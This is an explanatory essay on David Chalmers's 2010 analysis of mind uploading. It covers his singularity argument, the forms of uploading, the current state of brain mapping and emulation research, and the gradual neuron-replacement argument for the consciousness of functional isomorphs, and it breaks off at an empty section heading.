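# Chalmers on mind uploading: consciousness and survival after a singularity

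## The 2010 article and the two questions it asks about uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of the workings of a person's brain to a computer. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and philosophers disagree about what the result would be. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, asked whether an upload would be conscious or only behave as if it were, and whether a conscious upload would be the original person or a new person with the same memories. He concluded that an exact functional copy of a brain would probably be conscious. He could not decide whether a person survives when a machine scans and destroys the brain and then runs the copy. He was fairly confident that a person would survive if the brain were replaced part by part, and he called this the safest way to upload.

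The article discusses uploading only in its last third. The rest is about what happens when machines become more intelligent than people. Chalmers arrives at uploading from that topic, which explains why he asks his questions in the first person, as someone who may one day have to choose whether to upload.

### The argument for a singularity

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. The idea goes back to the statistician I.J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. That machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and so on.

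Other writers use the word "singularity" more loosely, for any accelerating technological change with unpredictable results, or more strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense depends on the idea of a speed explosion. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the computers themselves do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would happen in that time. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, since finite energy would be enough to stop it, but he thinks the limits probably lie far above human capacity. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and his argument needs only the intelligence explosion that Good described.

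To state it exactly he defines three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. Given AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
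3. Given AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows a few centuries in all. Chalmers chose these margins to be conservative. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban on the research. Chalmers defines the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be close to trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

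Chalmers brings up brain emulation well before uploading, as one of his reasons for the first line of the argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves), and that the emulation would count as AI. For this argument, he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had objected that a system could duplicate what a human does and still lack understanding or consciousness. The stipulation lets Chalmers postpone that objection, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything, but people deciding whether to become such machines would need to consider it first.

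### From superintelligence to uploading

The middle part of the article is about how to make a good outcome more likely. Chalmers first advises building AI from human beings if possible, by emulating or enhancing brains. Such systems would share most human values, and the people they were built from might live on in them. He then asks what place humans would have in a world with AI+ or AI++, and lists four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

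Chalmers dismisses extinction in a sentence. Under isolation, humans have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. He compares this to a society that shuts itself off from progress elsewhere, and expects many people to dislike it. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubts this would work, because the machines would run enormously faster, and he thinks human lives would lose much of their significance. Even if the machines cared above all for human happiness, he would much rather be their peer.

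That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They could enhance their brains, or emulate them and enhance the emulations. Chalmers thinks that in the long run, anyone who wants to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. He calls this migration from brain to computer uploading, whether it happens neuron by neuron or all at once, and whether or not it destroys the original brain.

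Chalmers argues for integration by eliminating the alternatives, from what he calls a self-interested standpoint. The argument gives no reason to upload to a person who would be content with a quiet life apart from the machines. For anyone who finds the argument appealing, the first question is "Will I survive uploading?" Chalmers divides this into two questions: will the uploaded version of me be conscious, and will it be me?

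### What the two questions mean

In Chalmers's sense, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to see a colour, hear a voice, feel or think, but presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence, wakefulness and the ability to describe one's own state, though in people these usually go together.

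The difference matters because facts about structure and behaviour do not seem to settle facts about experience. Chalmers borrows the example of Mary from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about the physical processes involved in seeing colours but does not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, it seems that someone could have a complete physical description of a mouse without knowing what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all. No instrument detects consciousness directly, so if an upload talked and acted exactly as its original did, that alone would not prove that it had experiences.

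Philosophers call a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experiences a zombie. Chalmers thinks that if all that remains of him is an unconscious upload, then arguably he no longer exists, and any existence he still has is at best "a sort of zombified existence". Showing that an upload is not conscious would therefore nearly settle whether the person survives, but showing that it is conscious would not, because the word "same" is ambiguous.

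Philosophers call two new copies of one edition of a book qualitatively identical because they are exactly alike, or nearly so. The copies are not numerically identical, because they are two books, and a reader who burns one still has the other. Numerical identity can also hold without qualitative identity. A woman of sixty shares few qualities with the child she was at six, yet she and the child are one person. "Will it be me?" is a question about numerical identity, since nobody doubts that a good upload would be very much like the original.

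Chalmers separates the two questions by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. He would still be alive if someone killed the twin. If someone killed him and spared the twin, he would die, which he regards as much worse, although the twin's survival might be some consolation. The twin is therefore a different person, even though their conscious states are the same. An upload could likewise have the same conscious states and all the memories of the original person, and it would still be an open question whether that person had survived.

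Chalmers uses "optimistic" for the view that the upload is the same person as the original, and "pessimistic" for the view that it is not. Some pessimists think an upload would not be conscious and so would not be a person. Others think it would be a conscious person, but a new one. If the procedure destroys the original brain, optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the person being uploaded survives.

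These questions also arise outside computing. Philosophers have long asked what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time, and Chalmers acknowledges that much of his discussion extends Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit wrote about teletransportation rather than uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter.

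### The talk, the article and the symposium

Chalmers recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to his critics, that he first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He came across the word "singularity" in 1997 on the website of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit finally led him to work the ideas out. McCabe's press release, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), announced that the Singularity Institute would hold the conference in New York on 3 and 4 October. Chalmers spoke on the first day, and Wood, who heard the talk, called him the star speaker of the day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009).

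If a reporter heard him correctly, Chalmers's emphasis on emulation shifted between his 2009 talk and the 2010 article. The reporter wrote in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that Chalmers rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligent AI and wanted to evolve programs in simulated worlds. In the article he still recommends simulated worlds, as a precaution, but he also uses emulation to support his first premise, and his first recommendation is human-based AI.

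Chalmers put the paper online in 2010, before a conference on consciousness in Tucson. In the note announcing it (2010), he said he thought this was the first time he had written at any length about personal identity, a topic he had mostly avoided because "it confuses me too much". In the article he argues for one side on consciousness, but on identity he gives arguments for both views and admits that he has no settled opinion.

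The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed the article later that year, on pages 7 to 65 of volume 17, with a call for responses at the end. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, recalls in his *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed on a symposium at one of the closing parties of the Tucson conference. The commentaries filled two issues in 2012. The publisher Imprint Academic's contents page for the first lists Awret's introduction and thirteen commentaries. The second contained the remaining commentaries and Chalmers's reply. In 2016 the collection was republished as a book edited by Awret.

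Chalmers opens his reply by counting the 26 contributions. Nine contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. The rest came from fields including physics, economics, psychiatry and cultural studies, along with two writers and a researcher at the Singularity Institute. By his rough tally, about four articles wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. (These figures add up to 25 because he does not place the philosopher Richard Brown on either side.) About twelve articles dealt mainly with whether there will be a singularity or human-level AI. Only three dealt mainly with consciousness, by Brown, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Three more dealt mainly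 with personal identity, by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, the philosopher Barry Dainton, and the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who wrote together. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky also raised doubts about uploading in the course of other arguments, but the last third of Chalmers's 2010 article still got much less scrutiny than the forecast in the first third.

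Many readers know that last third from Chalmers (2014), *Mind Uploading*, which reprints it as the chapter "Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis" in *Intelligence Unbound*, edited by Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick. The chapter keeps most of the wording but omits nearly all of pages 57 to 62 of the original. On those pages Chalmers asks whether survival is a further fact, one that complete knowledge of a person's physical and mental states would leave open, and considers the deflationary view that there is no such deep fact. He had told readers of the article that they could skip this material if they had no stomach for it. The chapter goes straight from rebuilding people out of records to the "Upshot".

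In 2010 Chalmers considers how each form of uploading would fare if the further-fact view were true and if the deflationary view were true, and he calls gradual uploading the safest because it does best in both cases. After the cut, the chapter keeps this verdict without the reasoning. Chalmers also still promises there to explain later why he is unsure about theories of identity, but the pages where he comes closest to doing so are gone. Anyone citing him on further facts or deflation needs the 2010 article.

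## The forms of uploading and whether they could be carried out

Chalmers distinguishes several forms of uploading by how fast the brain's work moves to the computer, what happens to the original brain, and whether the information comes from the brain itself or from records of the person.

| What varies | Form | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gradual | Devices take over from parts of the brain bit by bit |
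| | Instant | The copy starts running as soon as the scan is complete |
| | Delayed | Someone stores the scan and starts the copy later |
| Fate of the original | Destructive | The procedure destroys the brain |
| | Nondestructive | The brain stays alive and intact |
| Source | The brain | A scanner or device reads the brain directly |
| | Records (reconstructive) | Someone rebuilds the mind from scans, writings and recordings |

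Gradual uploading leaves no biological brain at the end, so strictly it is destructive too, and Chalmers at one point writes of "gradual (destructive) uploading". When he contrasts the two, he uses "destructive" for a procedure that scans a whole brain, destroys it in the process and then runs the copy.

### Slicing the brain

Many people expect destructive uploading to be the first form that works. Chalmers illustrates it with serial sectioning, in which technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model, which must also accurately simulate how neurons behave over time. Chalmers says the result might be an emulation of the original brain.

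Chalmers is right to be cautious, because the slices come from a brain that has stopped working. They can show that one neuron meets another at a synapse, the junction through which neurons signal to each other, but they do not directly show how strongly the first affects the second or how the connection changes with use. That information has to come from measurements of the living brain, or from general rules that relate a neuron's structure to its function.

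### Replacing neurons one at a time

The usual example of gradual uploading is nanotransfer, which places one or more tiny devices, perhaps robots, in the living brain. Each device attaches itself to a single neuron and learns to simulate its behaviour and which other neurons it connects to. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may leave the neuron's receptors and effectors (the parts that receive and send signals) in place and pass the processing to an outside computer by radio. The device then moves on to another neuron, and the process repeats until emulations have replaced every neuron. By then the computer may be doing all the processing.

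Here the device observes a working neuron, so nobody has to infer the neuron's behaviour from its shape, but the engineering is much harder. Chalmers allows that the process could take hours, months or years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if a device needed one hour for each, roughly ten million devices would have to work at once to finish within a year. Each device would also have to detect every input to its neuron, often through thousands of synapses, without disturbing the surrounding tissue.

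### Scanning a living brain

Nanotransfer could in principle be nondestructive, if the devices learned what the neurons do without replacing them. Chalmers calls a scanner that works from outside the skull the "holy grail". Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) already works this way, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen across regions that each contain a great many neurons. An uploading scanner would need to record the activity of single neurons and synapses. In 2010 Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, though he noted that imaging was improving fast.

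Chalmers's assessment still holds. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) judge that noninvasive methods are too imprecise to pick out individual neurons or their spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal). Invasive methods do better, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical obstacles to keep single-neuron recording of a whole mammalian brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

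### The assumption that a computer can do what neurons do

All these methods assume that for each neuron, and any other part of the brain that matters, there is a program that gives the same outputs as that part when given the same inputs. Chalmers calls this a substantive claim. If neurons did something that no program could reproduce, no computer could run a functional isomorph of the brain, a system that matches it part for part. When he discusses uploading, he assumes that isomorphs are possible so that he can ask whether they would be conscious.

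Chalmers's reasons come from the emulation argument for AI. He takes the brain to be a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws, because every organ of the body seems to be one. He thinks a computer could, if necessary, simulate the brain's physics to any desired accuracy. He is a dualist about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that nonphysical processes drive the brain in ways that cannot be emulated. He does not regard the question as entirely settled.

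The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build the same processes into an artificial system. That reply is enough for his forecast about AI, which does not require the AI to be a computer program. But if Penrose were right, a person could not be uploaded as software on an ordinary computer, though engineers might still be able to replace the person's neurons with artificial parts that used the right quantum processes.

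The assumption also does not specify how much detail a good copy needs. A program that tracked every molecule in the brain might satisfy the assumption but require a computer far more powerful than any that people will build. The two symposium contributors who doubted uploading questioned both whether it is possible in principle and whether it could be done in practice.

### Greenfield on plasticity

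The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield offered her commentary as a set of "reality checks" on the philosophy (Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*). As Awret summarises it, she denies that the brain is computational and rejects the premises that it is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. She accepts that replacing neurons one by one is a coherent thought experiment, but considers it meaningless in practice. Her main reason is plasticity, the ability of neurons to adapt to new situations, which means they are not fixed components that an engineer could swap for equivalents.

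Chalmers answers that a simulation can include a neuron's adaptation as well as its fixed behaviour. Greenfield herself notes that this would mean simulating all the chemical machinery that makes a neuron plastic. Chalmers considers this a difference in degree, not kind. It may be unrealistic in the near term, but he sees little reason to think it impossible within centuries.

This answers plasticity as an objection in principle, because a program can include a rule for how a neuron changes as well as a rule for how it fires. It does not answer Greenfield's broader claim that the brain is not computational, against which Chalmers can offer only his general reasons for thinking that brains are machines. Plasticity also makes nanotransfer harder. A device that monitors a neuron for an hour may detect how it responds now, but to replace the neuron permanently, the device also needs information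 about how the neuron would have changed over the following years.

### Plotnitsky on complexity and exact copying

Chalmers's argument for emulation requires that microphysical processes can be simulated arbitrarily closely, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that they cannot. Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate in any reasonable time, and that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe.

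Chalmers responds to the problem of the brain's complexity by allowing a long time to solve it. In a 2008 roadmap, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that brain emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers is a little sceptical of that, but he thinks that by the end of this century people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allows another century for whatever remains of the internal structure of neurons and the overall architecture of the brain, and one more for the body and its environment. He admits that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

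Chalmers replies that uploading does not require an exact copy. The simulation has to match the essential components of the cognitive system to within something like the range of background noise. The upload would then behave as the person might have in similar circumstances, even if not exactly as they would have.

This is a sensible standard, because brains are noisy and no one would expect a person to act identically if the same day could be run twice. But background noise varies at random, whereas a model that leaves out some chemical signal will be wrong in the same direction every time, and even a small error of that kind could matter. Nobody yet knows which components are essential, either. The standard is also in some tension with the rest of Chalmers's case. He argues that uploads would be conscious if their components duplicated neurons perfectly, but in reply to Plotnitsky he promises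 only an approximation. Someone who accepts both has to add that small, noise-like departures make no difference to whether a system is conscious.

### How far the mapping and recording of brains has got

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three tasks: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. They use "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers does. They call a model that only matches a brain's outputs a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for one that matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail.

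A map of a nervous system's wiring, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse, is a connectome. These are the largest maps and recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues found in autumn 2025:

| Animal | Largest map of the wiring | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Complete, about ten datasets | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, reconstruction under way | About 80% of the brain |
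| Fruit fly | Complete for an adult female brain and a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million, roughly 1% of the brain |
| Human | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Small, localised samples from patients |

The human sample contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. Size is the main obstacle to going further. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 times as much.

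The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100, a human connectome would cost more than eight trillion dollars. For a mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image all 70 million neurons and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues think that newer AI tools have since brought the cost of correction down to about that of imaging.

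Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once with single-neuron detail, and the closest attempts use methods too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. The recordings last minutes or hours, and most require the animal's head to be held still. Recording must also keep up with a living brain, whereas mapping can be done slowly because the tissue is dead and preserved.

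The wiring of mammalian brains can be mapped, but the activity of a whole mammalian brain cannot be recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to apply those rules to mammals. If human emulation is ever achieved this way, an upload's neurons would behave largely according to rules learned from other brains. The approach is made harder by the limits of electron microscopy, the standard way of mapping synapses, which reveals little about a neuron's transmitters, receptors and ion channels. These help determine how strong its connections are.

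### What the models of small animals reproduce

Models of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons, now reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body and environment. An article from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) quotes sceptics' complaint that there is still "no convincing digital worm." For the fruit fly, an earlier model of the whole brain predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

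*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) presented a more demanding test. The team turned the map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons with 35.7 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team took every parameter from the earlier brain model and tuned none, so that whatever the network got right would come from the wiring.

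They then connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. Across nine arenas with 32 odour sources, the fly reached 95% of the sources. When they shuffled the wiring without changing how many connections each neuron had or whether those connections excited or inhibited, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the fly's own leg commands with its senses cut off, it reached 2%.

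So the measured wiring matters a great deal. The 95% still overstates what the network does, because a hand-written rule handles much of the steering by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right and turning the fly accordingly. The network mainly supplies one number to this rule, which sets how strongly the odour attracts or repels the fly. When the team set that number by hand in a smaller arena with three sources, the fly with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 sources on average, and a fly without its mushroom body (the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells) reached all three.

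Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose function was known from experiments on living flies. Seven behaved as expected. Some of the failures show what a wiring diagram leaves out. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to drive its muscle neuron, because the two are joined partly by electrical synapses, which the diagram does not record. In the smell pathway, 68% of the mushroom body's main cells fired in response to any odour, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and most kept firing after the input stopped. The team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength to bring the activity into the normal range.

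Without that change, the simulated fly also learned incorrectly. It learned to avoid an odour when the odour was paired with a punishment signal, but also when it received the punishment signal alone. After the change, only the pairing taught it to avoid the odour. The model also has no spontaneous activity and no neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond.

Training can hide such gaps. Controllers with a fly's connectome built in, like the one described in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), can move a body well, but Minnick and colleagues point out that a trained interface can do this regardless of the wiring. In one experiment they cite, researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly.

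These tests do not show whether a model reproduces one particular individual, as an upload must. Minnick and colleagues compared their model with what experimenters know about fruit flies in general, but a person considering uploading would want to know whether the copy had their own memories and habits. In 2026 *The Verge* ran an article headed "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer" (cited in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, 2026), and the same could be said of Minnick and colleagues' model.

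### Which form the research leads towards

Recent forecasts are more optimistic than Chalmers was. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), models of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost of a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", whereas Chalmers allowed for two or three centuries. The field has been overoptimistic before, as with the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain and found several of its goals harder to reach than its founders expected.

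If the forecasts are right, the research leads to destructive and probably delayed uploading. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses requires fixing it chemically after death, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick and imaging each one. This is serial sectioning with chemicals instead of freezing. The reconstruction then takes a long time, so the copy could not start at once. Zanichelli and colleagues would also use recordings made while the brain was alive to help set the model's parameters.

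The survey describes no comparable programme for gradual uploading. None of the three tasks it tracks involves putting an artificial neuron into a living brain. The nearest thing is a proposal to activate and silence a worm's neurons one at a time with light and measure how the others respond. This resembles the step in which a nanotransfer device learns what its neuron does, but it covers 300 neurons rather than 86 billion, and no device is ready to take over from them. Scientists are therefore closest to the form of uploading that Chalmers says he would hesitate to undergo.

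## Functional isomorphs and the gradual replacement argument

Chalmers sets the engineering problems aside and asks whether an upload that is a perfect functional isomorph of the brain would be conscious. He thinks it very probably would be, mainly because of a thought experiment in which computer parts replace a person's neurons one at a time.

### What makes two systems isomorphs

The exact definition is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where Chalmers works out the thought experiment in full. A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. To specify it, one states how many components the system has, how many states each can be in, and how the states depend on each other and on the inputs. If s₁, …, sₙ are the present states of n components, the dependencies have this form:

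next sᵢ = fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, inputs)
next outputs = g(s₁, …, sₙ)

A system's functional organization does not depend on what its components are made of. A brain and a silicon machine have the same organization if each divides into the same number of parts, whose states affect one another according to the same functions.

Chalmers adds two conditions. First, the description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances. Describing the brain as two hemispheres that affect each other is not enough, because many things very unlike a brain fit that description. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough. Second, the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time, since a sleeping twin may have the same wiring as a waking one but does not share her experiences.

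An isomorph must therefore do more than behave like the original. A machine that gave all of a person's answers by looking them up in an enormous table would not be an isomorph, because its parts would not interact as the person's neurons do.

Suppose a person and their upload both look at a red ball. In the upload, light reaches an artificial eye. This activates the counterpart of the optic nerve, then those of the lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay between the eyes and the cortex), the visual cortex and later brain areas. The activity ends in an action, such as reaching for the ball with a robotic or virtual arm. Wherever a neuron would fire in the person, the matching element enters the state that corresponds to firing. Both say the ball is red. But no neuron fires in the upload and no chemical crosses a synapse, and philosophers disagree about whether, without these, the upload sees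 red as the person does or has any experience at all.

### Biological and functionalist theories

A biological theory of consciousness, as Chalmers uses the term, holds that consciousness is essentially biological and that no nonbiological system can have it. A functionalist theory holds that consciousness depends on causal organization, so a nonbiological system can be conscious if its parts interact in the right way. Chalmers says Block and Searle are sympathetic to biological theories, while he and Dennett are sympathetic to functionalist ones. Uploads almost certainly can be conscious if a functionalist theory is true, but if a biological theory is true they cannot be, and nobody can survive consciously as an upload.

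Chalmers treats biological and functionalist theories of consciousness as theories of its physical correlates, the physical conditions under which it exists in the actual world, and not as theories of what consciousness is. In the philosophy of mind, "functionalism" often refers to the view that a mental state simply is whatever plays a certain causal role. Chalmers does not accept that view of conscious experience. He is a property dualist, so he holds that experience involves fundamental properties over and above the physical ones.

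Some people were puzzled that a dualist could believe in conscious machines. Chalmers answers that dualism and machine consciousness are largely separate issues. A dualist thinks something in nature links experience to physical systems, and that link could depend on a system's organization or on its biology. Chalmers finds it hard to see why restricting consciousness to creatures with our biology would be more in the spirit of dualism.

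### The default position

Chalmers admits that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but he says the same is true of a system of neurons and considers the gap in understanding equally wide. Since nobody knows of a principled difference that would let only biological systems be conscious, he thinks the default attitude should be that both biological and nonbiological systems can be.

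We can't yet explain how either neurons or silicon could produce consciousness, but every conscious person has direct evidence that at least one system of neurons is conscious, and nobody has comparable evidence about silicon. The default position is therefore a reason not to rule silicon out, but not, on its own, a reason to be confident that an upload would have experiences.

Block imagined the population of China organized so that its members interacted as neurons do, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Searle said something similar about water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a mass of neurons to produce a mind, and yet it happens. He concedes that these conflicting intuitions lead to a stand-off, and he offers the replacement argument to break it.

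More recently, in *Consciousness without biology*, Dung has looked for positive support elsewhere, proposing to study consciousness as a natural kind, a real category that explains patterns researchers can observe. He argues that we can already anticipate scientific developments that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to some nonbiological systems, and concludes that the laws of nature permit some such systems to be conscious. Chalmers wants the stronger conclusion that any isomorph of a conscious brain would be conscious.

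### The replacement argument

Suppose surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip. In Chalmers's detailed version, tiny transducers on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron, and because the two chips can communicate digitally, they no longer need the converters between them. The surgeons continue until every neuron is a chip. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, play a part in its organization, the surgeons replace those as well.

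The argument about this series of systems runs:

1. Each system in the series has the same functional organization as the original brain, so it behaves in the same way.
2. If the last system is not conscious, then consciousness either disappears at a single step or fades over several steps.
3. It does not disappear at a single step.
4. It does not fade.
5. Therefore the last system is conscious.

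Chalmers uses the gradual procedure to learn about isomorphs in general. If the silicon system at the end is conscious, it would be hard to explain why an identical system built all at once from a scan would not be. The argument therefore bears on destructive uploading too, although it does not show that the copy would be the same person.

To defend the third line, Chalmers divides the critical step into smaller ones. Suppose consciousness vanished when surgeons replaced a whole region of the brain. They could instead replace the region in ten pieces. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish at one of them, in which case the surgeons could divide that piece too. In the end, consciousness either fades or vanishes entirely when they replace a single neuron or part of one. Chalmers finds the second outcome extremely unlikely because, as he had argued in 1995,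 it would require a sharp break in the laws of nature unlike any known one, and the point where it happened would be arbitrary.

The fourth line is harder to defend. If consciousness fades, some systems in the series are still conscious but have simpler experiences than the original person. Chalmers gives the example of a three-dimensional colour space shrinking to black and white. In a footnote, he suggests measuring the complexity of an experience by, for instance, the number of bits of information in the conscious visual field.

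For example, the three dimensions might be hue, saturation and brightness. If a person can tell apart 100 steps along each (a made-up number), there are a million possible colours at each point of the visual field, and specifying one takes about 20 bits. If only brightness remains, there are 100 shades of grey, and specifying one takes about 6.6 bits. The person's experience has lost two thirds of its information about colour. The brain and its chips still process colour as before, however, so the person still sorts red balls from green ones and still says how vivid the red is.

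On this measure, a normal human experience has a high value and an unconscious system has a value of zero. If every system in the series has a definite number of bits, the series must either pass through values in between, in which case consciousness fades, or skip them all, in which case it disappears suddenly.

In the 1995 version, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. A system he calls Joe is halfway along the series. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Chalmers hears a roaring crowd, and has only a mild twinge of headache. But Joe complains about the noise and praises the bright uniforms exactly as Chalmers would. He is conscious and reasons normally, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences, and nothing could correct him.

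Consciousness fades when people fall asleep, but Chalmers points out that their functioning changes too, and that a drowsy person does not generally believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, dogs see fewer colours than people do and are worse at telling colours apart. Joe would be different because his experience would fade while his functioning stayed the same. Chalmers says that in all familiar cases, conscious beings who are rational and not distracted can generally judge their own experiences accurately, and he concludes that Joe's experience probably has not faded at all.

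The same reasoning applies to stranger systems. Chalmers allows that surgeons could replace the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to each other, or with one person who does all the work and keeps written records. If the organization stayed the same, the system would have experiences, which the person keeping the records would not share. Block and Searle regard such cases as reasons to reject functionalist theories, but Chalmers accepts them as consequences of his argument.

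### Whether a substitute can do everything a neuron does

Premise 1 requires chips that match neurons perfectly, and such chips may be impossible to make. Chalmers replies that even if nobody could make an isomorph out of silicon, it would still be true that isomorphs of conscious brains are conscious, which is his principle.

This reply preserves the principle, but the principle may then no longer apply to uploading. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is compatible with the hypothesis that only neurons, glia and similar cells could make up an isomorph of a brain, citing Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2016 paper on mind and metabolism and Rosa Cao's 2022 paper on functionalism. If that hypothesis is true, Chalmers could be right about isomorphs, but no upload would be one.

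Neurons do more than receive and send spikes. They take up glucose and oxygen, exchange chemicals with glial cells, and release substances that affect nearby cells and blood vessels. In the simulated fly described earlier, omitting electrical synapses alone stopped the escape jump from working. A substitute neuron would have to reproduce every effect that influences how the rest of the brain works, and nobody has a complete list of them.

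Someone who appeals to metabolism could be making either of two claims. The first, about engineering and computation, is that metabolism affects how neurons signal in ways a chip could not copy. If that is correct, the replacement argument never applies to chips. The second is that a chip could copy all the signalling, but consciousness requires metabolism itself. An isomorph could then lack consciousness, because the definition of an isomorph leaves out metabolism except where it affects behaviour. But someone who holds the second claim still has to explain whether consciousness would disappear suddenly or fade as the metabolizing cells are replaced one by one.

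Chalmers also considers the objection that replacing neurons might be impossible for a technical reason, such as a lack of room for the chip. He answers that gradual replacement would surely be possible between some pairs of isomorphs, and that it would be arbitrary to hold that consciousness depends on organization only in those cases. This reply is reasonable if the obstacle is a lack of space, but less convincing if neurons affect each other in too many ways for anything else to copy.

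### Small steps and sudden loss

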